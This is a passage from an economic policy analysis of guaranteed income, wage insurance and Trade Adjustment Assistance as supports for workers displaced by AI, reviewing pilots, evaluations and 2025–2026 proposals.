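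*Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor* (2026), a report by Poverty Solutions, the University of Michigan centre that ran the pilot, gives results after one year. About two-thirds of recipients spent some of the money on food and half spent some on housing, but they were not significantly less likely than the comparison group to have trouble with food, housing or utility bills. In each group, between 58 and 61 percent of people were short of food or worried about running out.

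The pilot could have missed a substantial benefit. Only 86 recipients answered the surveys. If the same number answered in the comparison group, cash would have had to reduce food insecurity by about 15 percentage points for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. The survey measure was also crude for people with irregular incomes. It counted people as food insecure if they had run short of food, or worried about it, "sometimes" or "often" in the past year, so someone whose bad months fell from eight to three might still have counted.

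In interviews, many recipients said they felt less stressed because they had a small buffer if a client paid late, according to Shaw's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*. This fits the steadier spending that Bartik and colleagues measured, but without interviews from the comparison group, it is hard to say how much the cash changed. Some recipients also said they had held back their businesses for fear of earning too much to keep Medicaid or food assistance. The pilot had obtained waivers so that its payments would not affect certain benefits, but a payment that did count as income could leave a freelancer worse off in a good month.

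The payments were also small, at $6,336 a year, or about 7 percent of what a family of four needs to live in Ann Arbor. Poverty Solutions expects to publish the final results by the end of 2026.

### Paid work compared with the same money

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied what work adds beyond its pay. Among 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, they gave some a job and others the same money without work.

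Some of the refugees got a job for two months. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. A second group received the same money for answering a weekly survey, and a third received only a small fee for the survey. The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and a few other outcomes into one index.

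| Compared with the small fee | Change in the wellbeing index |
|---|---|
| Job | +0.21 |
| Same money without the job | +0.06 (could be chance) |

The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than other refugees. Workers also felt physically ill less often and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. After the two months, 69 percent were willing to work another week for no pay.

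The clearest explanation Hussam and colleagues found was that people with jobs felt more valuable to their families. They found little sign that the social side of the work or its usefulness to the community mattered. The benefits were larger among men, according to *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, a summary by IPA, which carried out the study.

This is strong evidence that work can have a value of its own, but the setting was extreme. Refugees could not legally work, only 11 percent had worked in the previous month, and they spent about eight hours a day on naps, sitting idle and other leisure. The job, counting neighbors, was also easy, sociable and short. A laid-off accountant in Chicago has more ways to fill the day, and a guaranteed job might be much less pleasant than the one in the experiment. The experiment gave work to people who had none, and losing a career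 may feel different.

### The Marienthal job guarantee

Researchers have worried about the loss of work itself since at least the 1930s, when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory had closed. One woman told them she wanted to go back "not only for the money".

In October 2020 the municipality that includes Marienthal began a trial that offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. The jobs were voluntary and tailored to each person. The trial randomly assigned people within matched pairs to start in one of two waves, so *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. It also compared participants with similar people in other towns, and the town with a weighted average of other towns.

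Participants were better off financially and in other ways, such as wellbeing and social inclusion, but their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced other employment.

The programme provided work and wages together, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gain came from the work. Kasy and Lehner found that people still waiting for their jobs already reported better wellbeing, higher status and more social inclusion than similar people in other towns, which suggests that part of the gain didn't come from daily routine or colleagues. Knowing that a job was coming may have relieved their worry about money, or their fear that nobody wanted to hire them. A dependable income could also relieve the worry about money, but probably not that fear.

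### Retirement and other leisure that people choose

Research on retirement suggests that losing work is not always harmful. Chan and colleagues cite research in which about 70 percent of retirees had little change in wellbeing, about 25 percent had a dip followed by a recovery, and about 5 percent improved. No group had a lasting decline, although the research covered only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

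The main exception is the 20 to 30 percent of retirees who feel they were forced out of work. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers account for income and earlier health. Similarly, one study of mothers found that their wellbeing depended less on whether they had a job than on whether they had the arrangement they wanted. Mothers at home who wanted a job reported the worst adjustment.

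Retirement can harm people even when they choose it. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that it speeds up cognitive decline and slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average. However, people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose.

Most lottery winners keep working, even when they can afford to stop. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent did so, and in one American study the winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. But these winners also keep their pay and can quit whenever they like, while a displaced worker living on cash transfers has neither advantage.

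### Can cash make up for lost work?

The argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. Losing a job involuntarily harms people by more than the lost income can explain.
2. The remaining harm comes from losing things that work provides, such as structure, status and purpose.
3. Cash does not provide those things.
4. Most displaced people would not find them outside paid work.

If all four are true, a displaced worker who received the whole of their old salary would still be worse off than before.

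Good evidence supports the claim that job loss does more harm than lost income can explain. In Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a 79 percent higher risk of death in the year of the layoff and an 11 percent higher risk 20 years later, according to a study that Chan and colleagues cite. But Danish benefits don't replace all lost income, so part of the higher risk could be financial. Day-to-day mood seems to suffer less than health or life satisfaction, since many people enjoy their free time more than their jobs.

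It is less certain which losses cause the remaining harm. Jahoda argued that work gives people structure, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. The psychologist David Fryer answered that unemployment hurts mainly because people without money can't plan their lives. An Australian study of unemployed people found some support for both views. Financial strain was the best predictor of low wellbeing, but status, structure and shared purpose also mattered. The study surveyed people at only one point in time, so it can't show that the strain caused the distress, but it is a reason not to dismiss the role of money.

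The refugee experiment supports the premise that cash doesn't provide the other benefits of work. In the German trial, however, recipients felt more autonomous and had a stronger sense of purpose. Most of them had jobs, so the cash may have improved lives that already had structure and status. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a person could live well on cash alone.

Many retirees find these benefits outside paid work, so the argument's weakest premise is that people can't. Studies of older adults link as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week to better wellbeing, though some of that link is probably selection, since healthier and happier people are more likely to volunteer. The refugees' job, which took only about seven and a half hours a week, is better evidence that a small amount of activity can help. But a 35-year-old who has lost a career has fewer retired friends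 to spend the day with than a retiree does, and many more years to fill.

Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material support such as UBI falls "significantly short". The evidence they review supports a weaker conclusion, that money would not address all of the harm. They left out the basic income trials, and much of their evidence comes from people who lost their income and work at the same time, or who chose to stop working.

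### If joblessness became common

Critics of the argument reply that some of the harm comes from stigma. People expect healthy working-age adults to have a job, and someone without one may feel judged or ashamed. In that case, the harm could shrink if many other people lost their jobs too.

The best evidence that unemployment harms people partly through the label of being unemployed, and not only through empty days, comes from unemployed people who reach retirement age. A German study found that their life satisfaction rose significantly when they became retirees, although their income and daily routine barely changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age.

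Retirement may change more than the label, however, because retirees no longer have to apply for jobs, face rejections or worry that an official will stop their benefits. An unconditional payment could bring some of the same relief to younger people, even if their neighbors still disapproved of them. The dignity Ann Arbor's recipients described may be a small example of this relief, since they said nobody shamed them for needing help.

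A British study found that unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partner was also unemployed, or whose household or region had more unemployment. But the same conditions can make people with jobs less happy, perhaps because they feel insecure or can't leave a bad job. In the Danish research, job loss raised death rates by more where local unemployment was high, so less shame about being unemployed does not make up for worse prospects in every respect.

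The stigma argument would therefore be weakest in the early years of AI displacement, or if displacement affected only a few occupations. Translators who lost their work while most of their friends kept theirs would still be expected to have a job. If displacement were broad and lasting, that expectation might weaken, but nobody knows how quickly. Two-thirds of Americans in a recent poll said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

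## Wage insurance

If losing the work itself is part of the harm of job loss, support that gets people back into jobs has an advantage over cash transfers. Wage insurance is designed to do this, since it pays only people who take a new job at lower pay.

Few countries have tried wage insurance. Most require severance pay instead, according to IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* Private insurers don't offer wage insurance. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) suggests that this is partly because people who already expected to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it.

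### The formula

The best-studied scheme was part of TAA, the US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. From 2009 it offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over, using this formula:

yearly payment = 0.5 × (old yearly pay − new yearly pay)

Payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. Workers whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 a year got nothing. (Both limits were slightly higher until 2011.)

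Someone whose pay falls from $50,000 to $38,000 loses $12,000 a year. The insurance replaces half of that, or $500 a month, which brings the worker's income to $44,000 a year. Two full years of payments would total $12,000, so the $10,000 cap ends them after 20 months and income drops back to $38,000. The worker has then recovered $10,000 of a two-year loss of $24,000. Recipients received about $5,600 on average, and 85 percent never reached the cap.

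The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. Those benefits last 26 weeks in most states, so someone who took a year to find work could get at most 18 months of payments. State agencies paid workers directly, and employers generally did not know who was receiving the money.

### Why it should speed up the return to work

Economists usually model a job search as a series of offers at different wages. The worker accepts the first offer above some minimum, called the reservation wage. A worker with a higher minimum gets a better-paid job but waits longer for it.

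Wage insurance lowers that minimum because it makes waiting less worthwhile. Suppose a woman who used to earn $50,000 gets an offer of $36,000 and thinks she could find a $44,000 job if she kept looking. While the payments last, insurance raises her income to $43,000 in the first job and $47,000 in the second, which cuts the difference between them from $8,000 a year to $4,000. Each month of waiting also costs her more, since she gives up a month's share of $43,000 instead of $36,000.

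Insurance also gives her a reason to search harder. Any job that pays less than $50,000 is now worth more compared with staying unemployed, so each application has a higher expected return. A fixed bonus for finding work would do this too, but it adds the same amount to every offer, so unlike insurance it doesn't shrink the gain from holding out for better pay.

Wage insurance could lead her to settle for the $36,000 job when another month of searching would have found her the $44,000 one. Her wage may stay lower even after the payments end in two years. She also has less reason to move up during those two years, because a raise of $1,000 cuts her payment by $500. On the other hand, people who have been out of work for a long time tend to get worse offers, so returning quickly may protect her pay. We can't tell from theory alone whether wage insurance leads to worse jobs.

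### The US study

Hyman and colleagues matched TAA applications to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. All had steady earnings before losing their jobs. About 28,000 came from plants whose applications the government had approved. Everyone in that group could get training and extended unemployment benefits, but only those aged 50 or over could also get wage insurance. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design to compare workers on either side of 50. They excluded most workers who turned 50 soon after their layoff, because those workers became eligible while looking for work.

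Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. This would hide part of the effect of wage insurance. To correct for it, Hyman and colleagues used the other 48,500 workers as a comparison group. The government had denied their plants' applications, so they could not get wage insurance at any age, but the disability rules still changed for them at 50.

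| Two years after the job loss | Jump in employment at age 50 | Jump in earnings at age 50, as a share of old pay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved plants | +8.8 points | +7.0 points |
| Denied plants | −7.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Difference | about +16.5 points | about +14 points |

With this correction, eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. Some summaries report this as 8 to 17 percent, which is a much smaller effect. For example, if half the workers would have had jobs anyway, a rise of 17 percentage points is a 34 percent increase.

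Over four years, ineligible workers earned $68,630 and eligible workers earned $18,260 (27 percent) more, not counting the insurance payments. About two-thirds of the gain came from working more of the time. The first spell without work averaged almost six quarters for ineligible workers and was one quarter shorter for eligible workers. Eligible workers were no more likely to find a job eventually, and about 80 percent of both groups found one within four years.

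The study found no sign that wage insurance trapped workers in lower-paid jobs. In their first full quarter back at work, eligible workers earned $338 more than ineligible ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Measured as a share of old pay, the results rule out a fall of more than about 4 percent. The dollar estimate is less precise and can't rule out a fall of up to 11 percent. Eligible workers did not change employers more often or end up at noticeably different kinds of firm. The rest of the earnings gain came from higher pay among those with jobs, mostly in the fourth year, when the payments had ended and a trap should have been visible.

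Among workers who found jobs, those eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than ineligible workers to change industry within three years, although supporters had also hoped the program would help people move into growing industries. About 63 percent of the ineligible workers changed industry in that time.

#### How large is the effect?

Almost half of the estimated effect on employment at two years comes from the fall among denied workers, so the estimate depends heavily on whether they are a fair comparison. A check at age 55 supports the correction. The disability rules loosen again at that age but wage insurance does not change, and employment among approved workers drops by about as much as it does among denied workers at 50.

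The size of the effect is still surprising. The study estimates that the scheme paid out about $3,000 per eligible worker, yet these workers earned $18,000 more, or about $6 for every dollar paid. That is a very large response to a modest subsidy, although some of them presumably searched harder and then found jobs that paid too well to qualify. The study's model of job search predicts that insurance would shorten the first spell out of work by about half a quarter, which is only half the measured effect but within its margin of error.

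The estimated earnings gain also depends on the sample. The main estimate uses only approved plants where many workers were likely to claim, about half of the total. With looser or stricter versions of this rule, the four-year gain ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000. An earlier exploratory study, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), compared workers in their early fifties with workers in their late forties and found only small effects. The 2024 paper gives a reasonable explanation, which is that older workers find jobs less easily, so comparing broad age groups hides the jump at 50. There is good evidence that the scheme got people back to work sooner, but the true effect could be well below the headline figures.

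#### Whether it pays for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government saved $10,818 per eligible worker, just over half of it in unemployment benefits and the rest in taxes on higher earnings. They put the costs at about $2,970 in insurance payments and $149 in administration. The savings still exceed the costs if the study uses only approved workers and drops the correction.

A scheme outside TAA would probably save less. Workers in TAA could draw extended unemployment benefits for up to three years while they trained, so getting one of them back to work early could save months of payments. Most other workers' benefits run out after 26 weeks. At the study's rate of 19.3 percent, income tax on an extra $18,260 in earnings comes to about $3,500. That revenue alone would just cover the cost of the scheme, but not if the earnings gain were half as large.

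The economists claim the fiscal result only for a small programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. In Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary for general readers, they warn that employers might offer lower wages under a larger programme, knowing that some applicants would get a subsidy. If an employer cut a wage by $1,000, an insured worker would lose $500 and the government would pay the other $500. A large programme might also help insured workers partly at the expense of other job seekers.

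### Canada and Germany

The results from other countries are weaker. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project, unlike the US scheme, assigned wage insurance at random. In 1995 and 1996 it enrolled 8,144 people in five cities who had permanently lost a job after at least three years of continuous employment. It offered half of them 75 percent of the gap between their old and new earnings, up to $250 a week. To qualify, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the payments stopped two years after the offer.

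*Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer 2010) reports that the offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But 15 months after the offer, the group's average earnings were 4.6 percent lower than the comparison group's. A few people had probably taken worse jobs than they otherwise would have. The offer hardly changed how long people drew unemployment benefits, so it cost the government a net $1,340 per person. These results are much closer to what critics of wage insurance would predict.

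Only two in ten people in the group received any payments, mainly because six in ten did not find a job before the deadline. In focus groups, people said the offer didn't make them search harder but did make them consider entry-level jobs and other fields, which is consistent with a lower reservation wage.

Hyman and colleagues think the deadline may help explain why Canada's results were weaker. The US scheme had none, and more than 30 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. An earlier US pilot had a 26-week deadline, and few workers received payments from it. The deadline could also explain the lower earnings in Canada, since someone in week 25 had a strong reason to take whatever job was available. The trial's sample size, which Hyman and colleagues also mention, is a poor explanation. With about 4,000 people in each group, a difference in employment has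 a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so the trial could easily have detected an effect of the size they found.

Germany ran a scheme from 2003 to 2011 for unemployed people aged 50 or over. It paid half of the gap in take-home pay between the old job and the new one in the first year, and 30 percent in the second. The sums were often small. A single worker whose gross pay fell from 4,000 to 3,500 euros a month would have received 111 euros. People had to apply before starting the new job, and the wage had to meet the union or customary local rate. Fewer than 10,000 people had taken part by 2006.

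Earlier researchers had blamed a lack of information. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, tested this by sending a brochure to 2,600 randomly chosen unemployed men in October 2011 and comparing them with about 20,000 other eligible men. The brochure raised the share who knew about the scheme by about 20 percentage points, from roughly two-thirds.

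| Age | Used the scheme by end of 2011 | Found a job by end of 2011 | Found a job by end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | +2 points | −5 points | no clear effect |
| 55–59 | +3 points | no clear effect | +4 points |
| 60–64 | no effect | no effect | no clear effect |

Among men in their early fifties, the extra claims did not raise employment, so van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the money went to men who would have found work anyway. Employment did rise among men in their late fifties, but about half of the gain came after the scheme closed to new claims at the end of 2011. The subsidy can't have paid for those later jobs, although the brochure may have prompted some men to search for longer. The estimated effects also shrink when the researchers allow more fully for differences between the groups.

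The trial mainly suggests that lack of awareness was not the biggest barrier to using the scheme. Although most of the men knew about it, only about 1 percent used it. Only 14 percent found any job by the end of 2012, and wage insurance can do little for people who don't find work.

### Workers the formula doesn't suit

The US estimates apply to people close to 50, and younger workers might respond differently. A 30-year-old has more to lose from settling for a poor job, because the damage could last for decades, but also has longer to benefit from learning a new trade. Hyman and colleagues suggest that insurance might encourage younger workers to change industries, although it did not have that effect on workers near 50. Canada's trial was not limited to older workers, so its modest results may be a better guide to how younger workers would respond.

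The formula fits high earners badly.

| Old pay | New pay | Half the yearly gap | Paid over two years | Share of the two-year loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $32,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | $38,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | 42% |
| $80,000 | $48,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | 16% |
| $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 | 0% |

A software developer in the last row loses half their pay and gets nothing, because the new job pays more than $50,000. If the developer took a $50,000 job instead, the payments would reach the cap in under four months. A government could raise both the earnings limit and the cap, but it would then pay large sums to people who still earned more than most recipients had before their layoffs. The low limits make sense if the aim is to protect those in most need. If the aim is to get people back to work, there is a case for higher limits, because high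 earners may have savings that let them be selective, and a larger payment might lead them to take a job sooner.

Graduates who have never had a job have no previous wage to put into the formula. The self-employed are easier to cover. Under the US scheme, a displaced worker who started a business could still claim, and officials estimated an hourly wage from the business. But someone who had always been self-employed would have no employer's record of past pay.

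One solution is to replace the old wage with a fixed benchmark. Canada did this in another trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, which paid lone parents on welfare half of the gap between their earnings and a set amount if they found full-time work within a year. Hyman and colleagues report that its effects were very similar to those they found in the US, and that it also paid for itself. With a benchmark of $45,000, a graduate who took a $35,000 job would get $5,000 a year. But this no longer insures against a loss, and anyone starting out in a low-paid job could claim it, including people who would have taken the same job anyway. A government would therefore need some test of who had struggled to find work. Being on welfare served as that test in the Canadian project.

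### When the next job is also being automated

Voyer warns that wage insurance has little chance of success where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Canada's economy was doing well during the trial, but most people still missed the deadline.

The US study gives some reason for more optimism. It covers layoffs in the years around and after the Great Recession, and the effects did not differ significantly between counties with high and low unemployment, so wage insurance can evidently work in a weak labor market. But even in the worst of those counties, some employers in other industries were hiring, and most workers who found new jobs changed industry. If AI eliminated many kinds of office jobs at once, there might be fewer such openings, and more displaced people would compete for them.

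The formula would also work poorly for workers who are displaced more than once. Suppose a bookkeeper earning $50,000 loses her job to AI, takes a customer service job at $38,000, and loses that one to AI 18 months later. If she then finds work at $30,000, a new claim would pay $4,000 a year if it were based on her latest wage, or $10,000 if it were based on her original wage. Under the first rule, each pay cut would lower the baseline for the next claim, so wage insurance would cover less and less of what she had lost since the first layoff.

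Germany partly solved a similar problem. If someone took a lower-paid job under its scheme and became unemployed within two years, the pay cut did not reduce their unemployment benefits. A scheme for workers who lose jobs to AI could likewise base later claims on the original wage. That would protect people better and make it less risky to try an occupation with an uncertain future. It would also cost more, and the original wage would eventually become a poor guide to what a person could earn now.

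The effect of wage insurance also depends on how quickly workers lose value to employers while out of work. In the model that Hyman and colleagues use, the reduction in time unemployed is about 40 percent smaller if wage offers don't get worse over time. AI could speed up the loss by making skills go out of date faster, which would make an early return to work more valuable. It could also slow the loss, because long spells without work might become so common that employers no longer held them against applicants.

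If wages kept falling across the economy, returning to work quickly would help less, because pay in the new job would also be falling and the insurance would run out after two years. Wage insurance can help people adjust to a lower wage, but it is a poor substitute for an income if that wage keeps falling.

### Proposals for AI displacement

Several proposals in 2025 and 2026 would extend wage insurance to people who lose work to AI. *Resilient by Design* proposes wage insurance for a short-lived rise in unemployment, when the aim is to move workers into other sectors.

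Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude AI models, takes a similar view in its economic policy framework. It recommends government-funded wage insurance, with a time limit and a cap, for the mildest of its three scenarios, in which unemployment stays around 5 percent but workers have to change jobs more often. Anthropic cites the US finding that wage insurance pays for itself and acknowledges that the Canadian and German evidence is less encouraging. It does not mention that the US finding comes from a small programme, although its proposal would presumably cover many more people. Anthropic also expects some of its recommended measures to be phased out if demand for labour falls permanently, because they could entrench the link between income and employment.

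OpenAI's plan of April 2026 would instead start wage insurance and cash payments automatically once displacement by AI reached set thresholds, and continue them until the labor market recovered, according to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*. An automatic trigger would avoid the delays of passing emergency legislation. But if the threshold were high, wage insurance would start only when jobs had become scarce, which is when it is least likely to help. The evidence fits Anthropic's timing better. A government that wants wage insurance to get people into new jobs should have it running while jobs are still plentiful, and rely more on cash payments if those jobs disappear.

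## Trade Adjustment Assistance and aid tied to the cause of job loss

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) mainly offered free training, with about two years of income support for people who enrolled in it. Wage insurance was a small part of the program. Deciding whether trade had caused a layoff was difficult, and deciding whether AI had caused one would probably be harder.

### From petition to payment

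A group of three or more workers from one employer could petition the Department of Labor for TAA, as could the employer, a union or a state career center. An investigator in Washington then examined whether imports had cut the employer's sales or the employer had moved production abroad, according to *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018). Investigators could subpoena company records. From 2002, workers could also qualify if their employer was a supplier or customer of a firm that trade had hurt. An approved petition covered everyone who lost a job at the plant within a window of about three years, including people who had not signed it.

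The state then got a list of names from the employer and invited those workers to apply individually. Suppose a furniture factory closed on 1 March and three of its workers petitioned on 1 May. Under the 2002 rules, described in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), the department had 40 days to decide, so approval would come by about 10 June. A machinist then had until early August to enrol in training or get a waiver, or she would lose the extra income. If she trained full time, TAA paid her tuition. When her 26 weeks of unemployment benefits ran out, TAA paid the same weekly amount for up to 78 more weeks, and for another 26 if she needed remedial classes.

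Trade Adjustment Assistance was generous by American standards. The median recipient got about $15,000 for each year of extended benefits and $7,500 for each year of training.

### A test that kept changing

Politicians created TAA partly to make lower tariffs acceptable. John F. Kennedy proposed it in his 1960 campaign, which helped him win union support, and Congress passed it in 1962 (Equitable Growth, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, 2026). Under the first version, 26 groups applied in more than six years, and officials turned down every one.

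| Period | What workers had to show | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–69 | Imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause | None until November 1969 |
| 1975–80 | Imports "contributed importantly" | 65% of claims in the late 1970s, 81% in 1980 |
| 1981–82 | Imports were a "substantial cause" | Under 15% of claims |

The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the test and gave officials 60 days to decide. They approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, more than half of them in 1980. Congress then tightened the test so that imports had to be at least as important as any other cause of job loss, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Approvals collapsed, partly because of the new wording and partly because Ronald Reagan's officials judged claims more harshly. Applications fell too, perhaps because many workers thought the programme had been abolished.

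Until 2009, TAA covered only workers who had made goods, so a call-center worker whose job moved to India could not qualify. Congress then admitted service workers and extended income support to up to two and a half years. With the recession adding to layoffs, officials approved about 280,000 workers in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980. But the programme's renewal always depended on the next deal over trade policy, and it lapsed in 2022 when Congress failed to renew it. People approved before then can still get help. The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which Linda Sánchez and other members of the U.S. House introduced in March, would revive it.

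### Whom it reached

TAA was meant for shocks like the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that the surge eliminated as many as 2 million U.S. jobs by the mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

These figures make the gap look somewhat wider than it was, because the 2 million job losses are a total over several years and the 130,000 is an annual figure. Spread evenly over six years, the losses would have been about 333,000 a year, and TAA would have covered at most 39 percent of them. The true share was probably lower, because some of the 130,000 had lost their jobs to imports from other countries.

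Even among eligible workers, D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half received a significant service, and only about half of those got training through TAA. Some of the others presumably found work quickly and didn't need help. But according to Equitable Growth, workers often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help. Workers with rent to pay could not wait while an investigator in Washington studied their employer's sales.

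### Two evaluations that disagree

The Labor Department commissioned D'Amico and Schochet's evaluation from two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. The researchers couldn't run a randomized trial because everyone who qualified for TAA was entitled to it. Instead, they matched participants from petitions approved in 2005 and 2006 to people on ordinary unemployment insurance from similar places, with similar ages, schooling, health, former pay and years in the job.

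About 66 percent of TAA participants received training, compared with 27 percent of the matched group. Participants earned less while they trained, and their earnings had not clearly overtaken the matched group's by the fourth year. Their total income over the four years was lower even with the extra benefits. D'Amico and Schochet put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, with participants bearing about half and taxpayers and everyone else the rest. Critics cited the result. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, for example, used it to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

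Hyman used differences in petition approval that were closer to random. The department assigned petitions mainly according to investigators' workloads and industry knowledge, and some investigators approved far more cases than others. Two groups of textile workers might therefore have had different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

In an invented example, a lenient investigator approves 80 percent of textile workers and a strict one approves 50 percent, and workers assigned to the lenient investigator later earn $1,500 a year more on average. Only 30 in every 100 workers are approved because they happened to get the lenient investigator, so the gain for those 30 must average $1,500 divided by 0.3, or $5,000 a year. Hyman applied this reasoning to Census records on about 300,000 workers, comparing people within the same industry.

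| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Similar people on unemployment insurance | Similar workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Follow-up | About four years | Ten years |
| Earnings | $3,300 lower in year four, or no different | About $50,000 higher over ten years |
| Return to society | −$53,802 per participant | Roughly 0 to 9 percent a year |

The evaluations disagree about whether TAA helped the people it served, but their two headline figures measure different things. The $53,802 includes the cost of the programme, while the $50,000 is only earnings.

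Much of the disagreement probably comes from who chose to take part. A worker with a job lined up has no reason to enrol in a two-year course, so TAA participants may have had worse prospects than people who looked similar in the data. When D'Amico and Schochet compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the $3,300 gap in fourth-year earnings disappeared. That comparison may make TAA look better than it was, because it leaves out everyone who found work quickly. Hyman's results are just as sensitive to the method. In a simple comparison, approved workers earned $964 a year less than denied workers after the training period, but when Hyman used the differences between investigators, he found that approved workers earned $10,256 a year more.

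Bad timing also hurt the participants in the earlier evaluation. About half of the trainees finished after the Great Recession had begun, by which time more of the comparison group had already gone back to work. The short follow-up is a weaker explanation for the difference from Hyman's results, because the gains Hyman found were largest soon after training and had vanished by the tenth year. D'Amico and Schochet should therefore have seen them in year four.

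Hyman's method is the better one, but the results look too large. The workers had earned an average of $26,880 a year before their layoffs, so a gain of $10,256 a year is 38 percent of their old pay. That gain is averaged over everyone whose petition succeeded, so if only half of them used the programme, each user would have had to gain about $20,500 a year. The figures also don't fit together well, since nine years at $10,256 comes to about $92,000, while the ten-year total is $50,000. This may be partly because the total counts years missing from the data as years of zero earnings.

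TAA therefore probably raised its users' earnings for several years, though the size of the increase is uncertain. It is less clear that the gains justified the program's cost. Even by Hyman's estimates, the extra taxes workers paid did not cover that cost.

Hyman's estimate applies to borderline cases, in which one investigator would have blamed trade and another would not, and AI would produce many of those. It also matters for AI that the gains came largely from workers who moved. In areas with high unemployment, approval made people about 20 percentage points more likely to work in a different local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. They could do so because other places and industries were still hiring after the China shock.

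### Compensation and political backlash

TAA had a political purpose as well as helping workers. According to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), an early study, one of the program's goals was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". D'Amico and Schochet calculate that if TAA helped even modestly to pass free-trade policies, its benefits would exceed its costs.

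Equitable Growth describes three studies that support the political argument:

- Yotam Margalit found that voters in the 2004 election punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had denied a greater share of TAA applications.
- Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found, in 25 years of data, that counties with more successful TAA petitions produced fewer requests for tariff protection. Rejected petitions had no such effect.
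- Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher approval rates.

These are comparisons between places, and places where petitions succeeded may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions. Margalit did check that officials had not denied more claims in Democratic counties. The pattern is at least plausible, and it suggests that a strict test could backfire, because people who are invited to apply for help and then told that AI did not cause their job loss might end up angrier than if the government had never offered it.

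The unions' support for compensation did not last. By the 1970s many called TAA "burial insurance" because it paid workers after they lost jobs that the unions had wanted the government to protect.

### Proving that AI cost someone a job

Imports leave evidence, since customs records show what entered the country, customers can say whether they switched to a foreign supplier, and a factory's move to Mexico is hard to hide. Even so, investigators reached different decisions about similar groups of workers. An investigator who approved 10 percent more of all cases was about 6 percentage points more likely to approve any particular worker's petition. Hyman could measure the programme's effects only because decisions about whether trade had caused job losses were partly arbitrary.

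AI would leave less evidence than trade does of why workers lost their jobs. A law firm might lay off ten paralegals in the same year that it buys AI research software, loses a large client and moves to a cheaper office. The partners may not know how many of the ten they would have kept without the software. A second firm that uses no AI might lay off its paralegals because a rival that uses AI has cut prices. Those workers would also have lost their jobs to AI, but an investigator would find only falling sales in their employer's records.

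Investigators would also depend heavily on what employers tell them. TAA petitions from companies had an approval rate 22 percentage points higher than those from state career centers. Employers' answers could be as unreliable as the reasons they give in layoff announcements, and an employer who wanted to help departing staff could blame AI without losing anything.

Congress has started by seeking better data. According to *Is AI Killing Jobs?* in the *Chicago Policy Review*, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025, would make larger employers report each quarter how many layoffs, new hires and unfilled positions were "substantially" due to AI. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Legal penalties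 might make employers report more carefully, but they wouldn't help an employer who doesn't know whether AI caused a layoff.

#### Losses without a layoff

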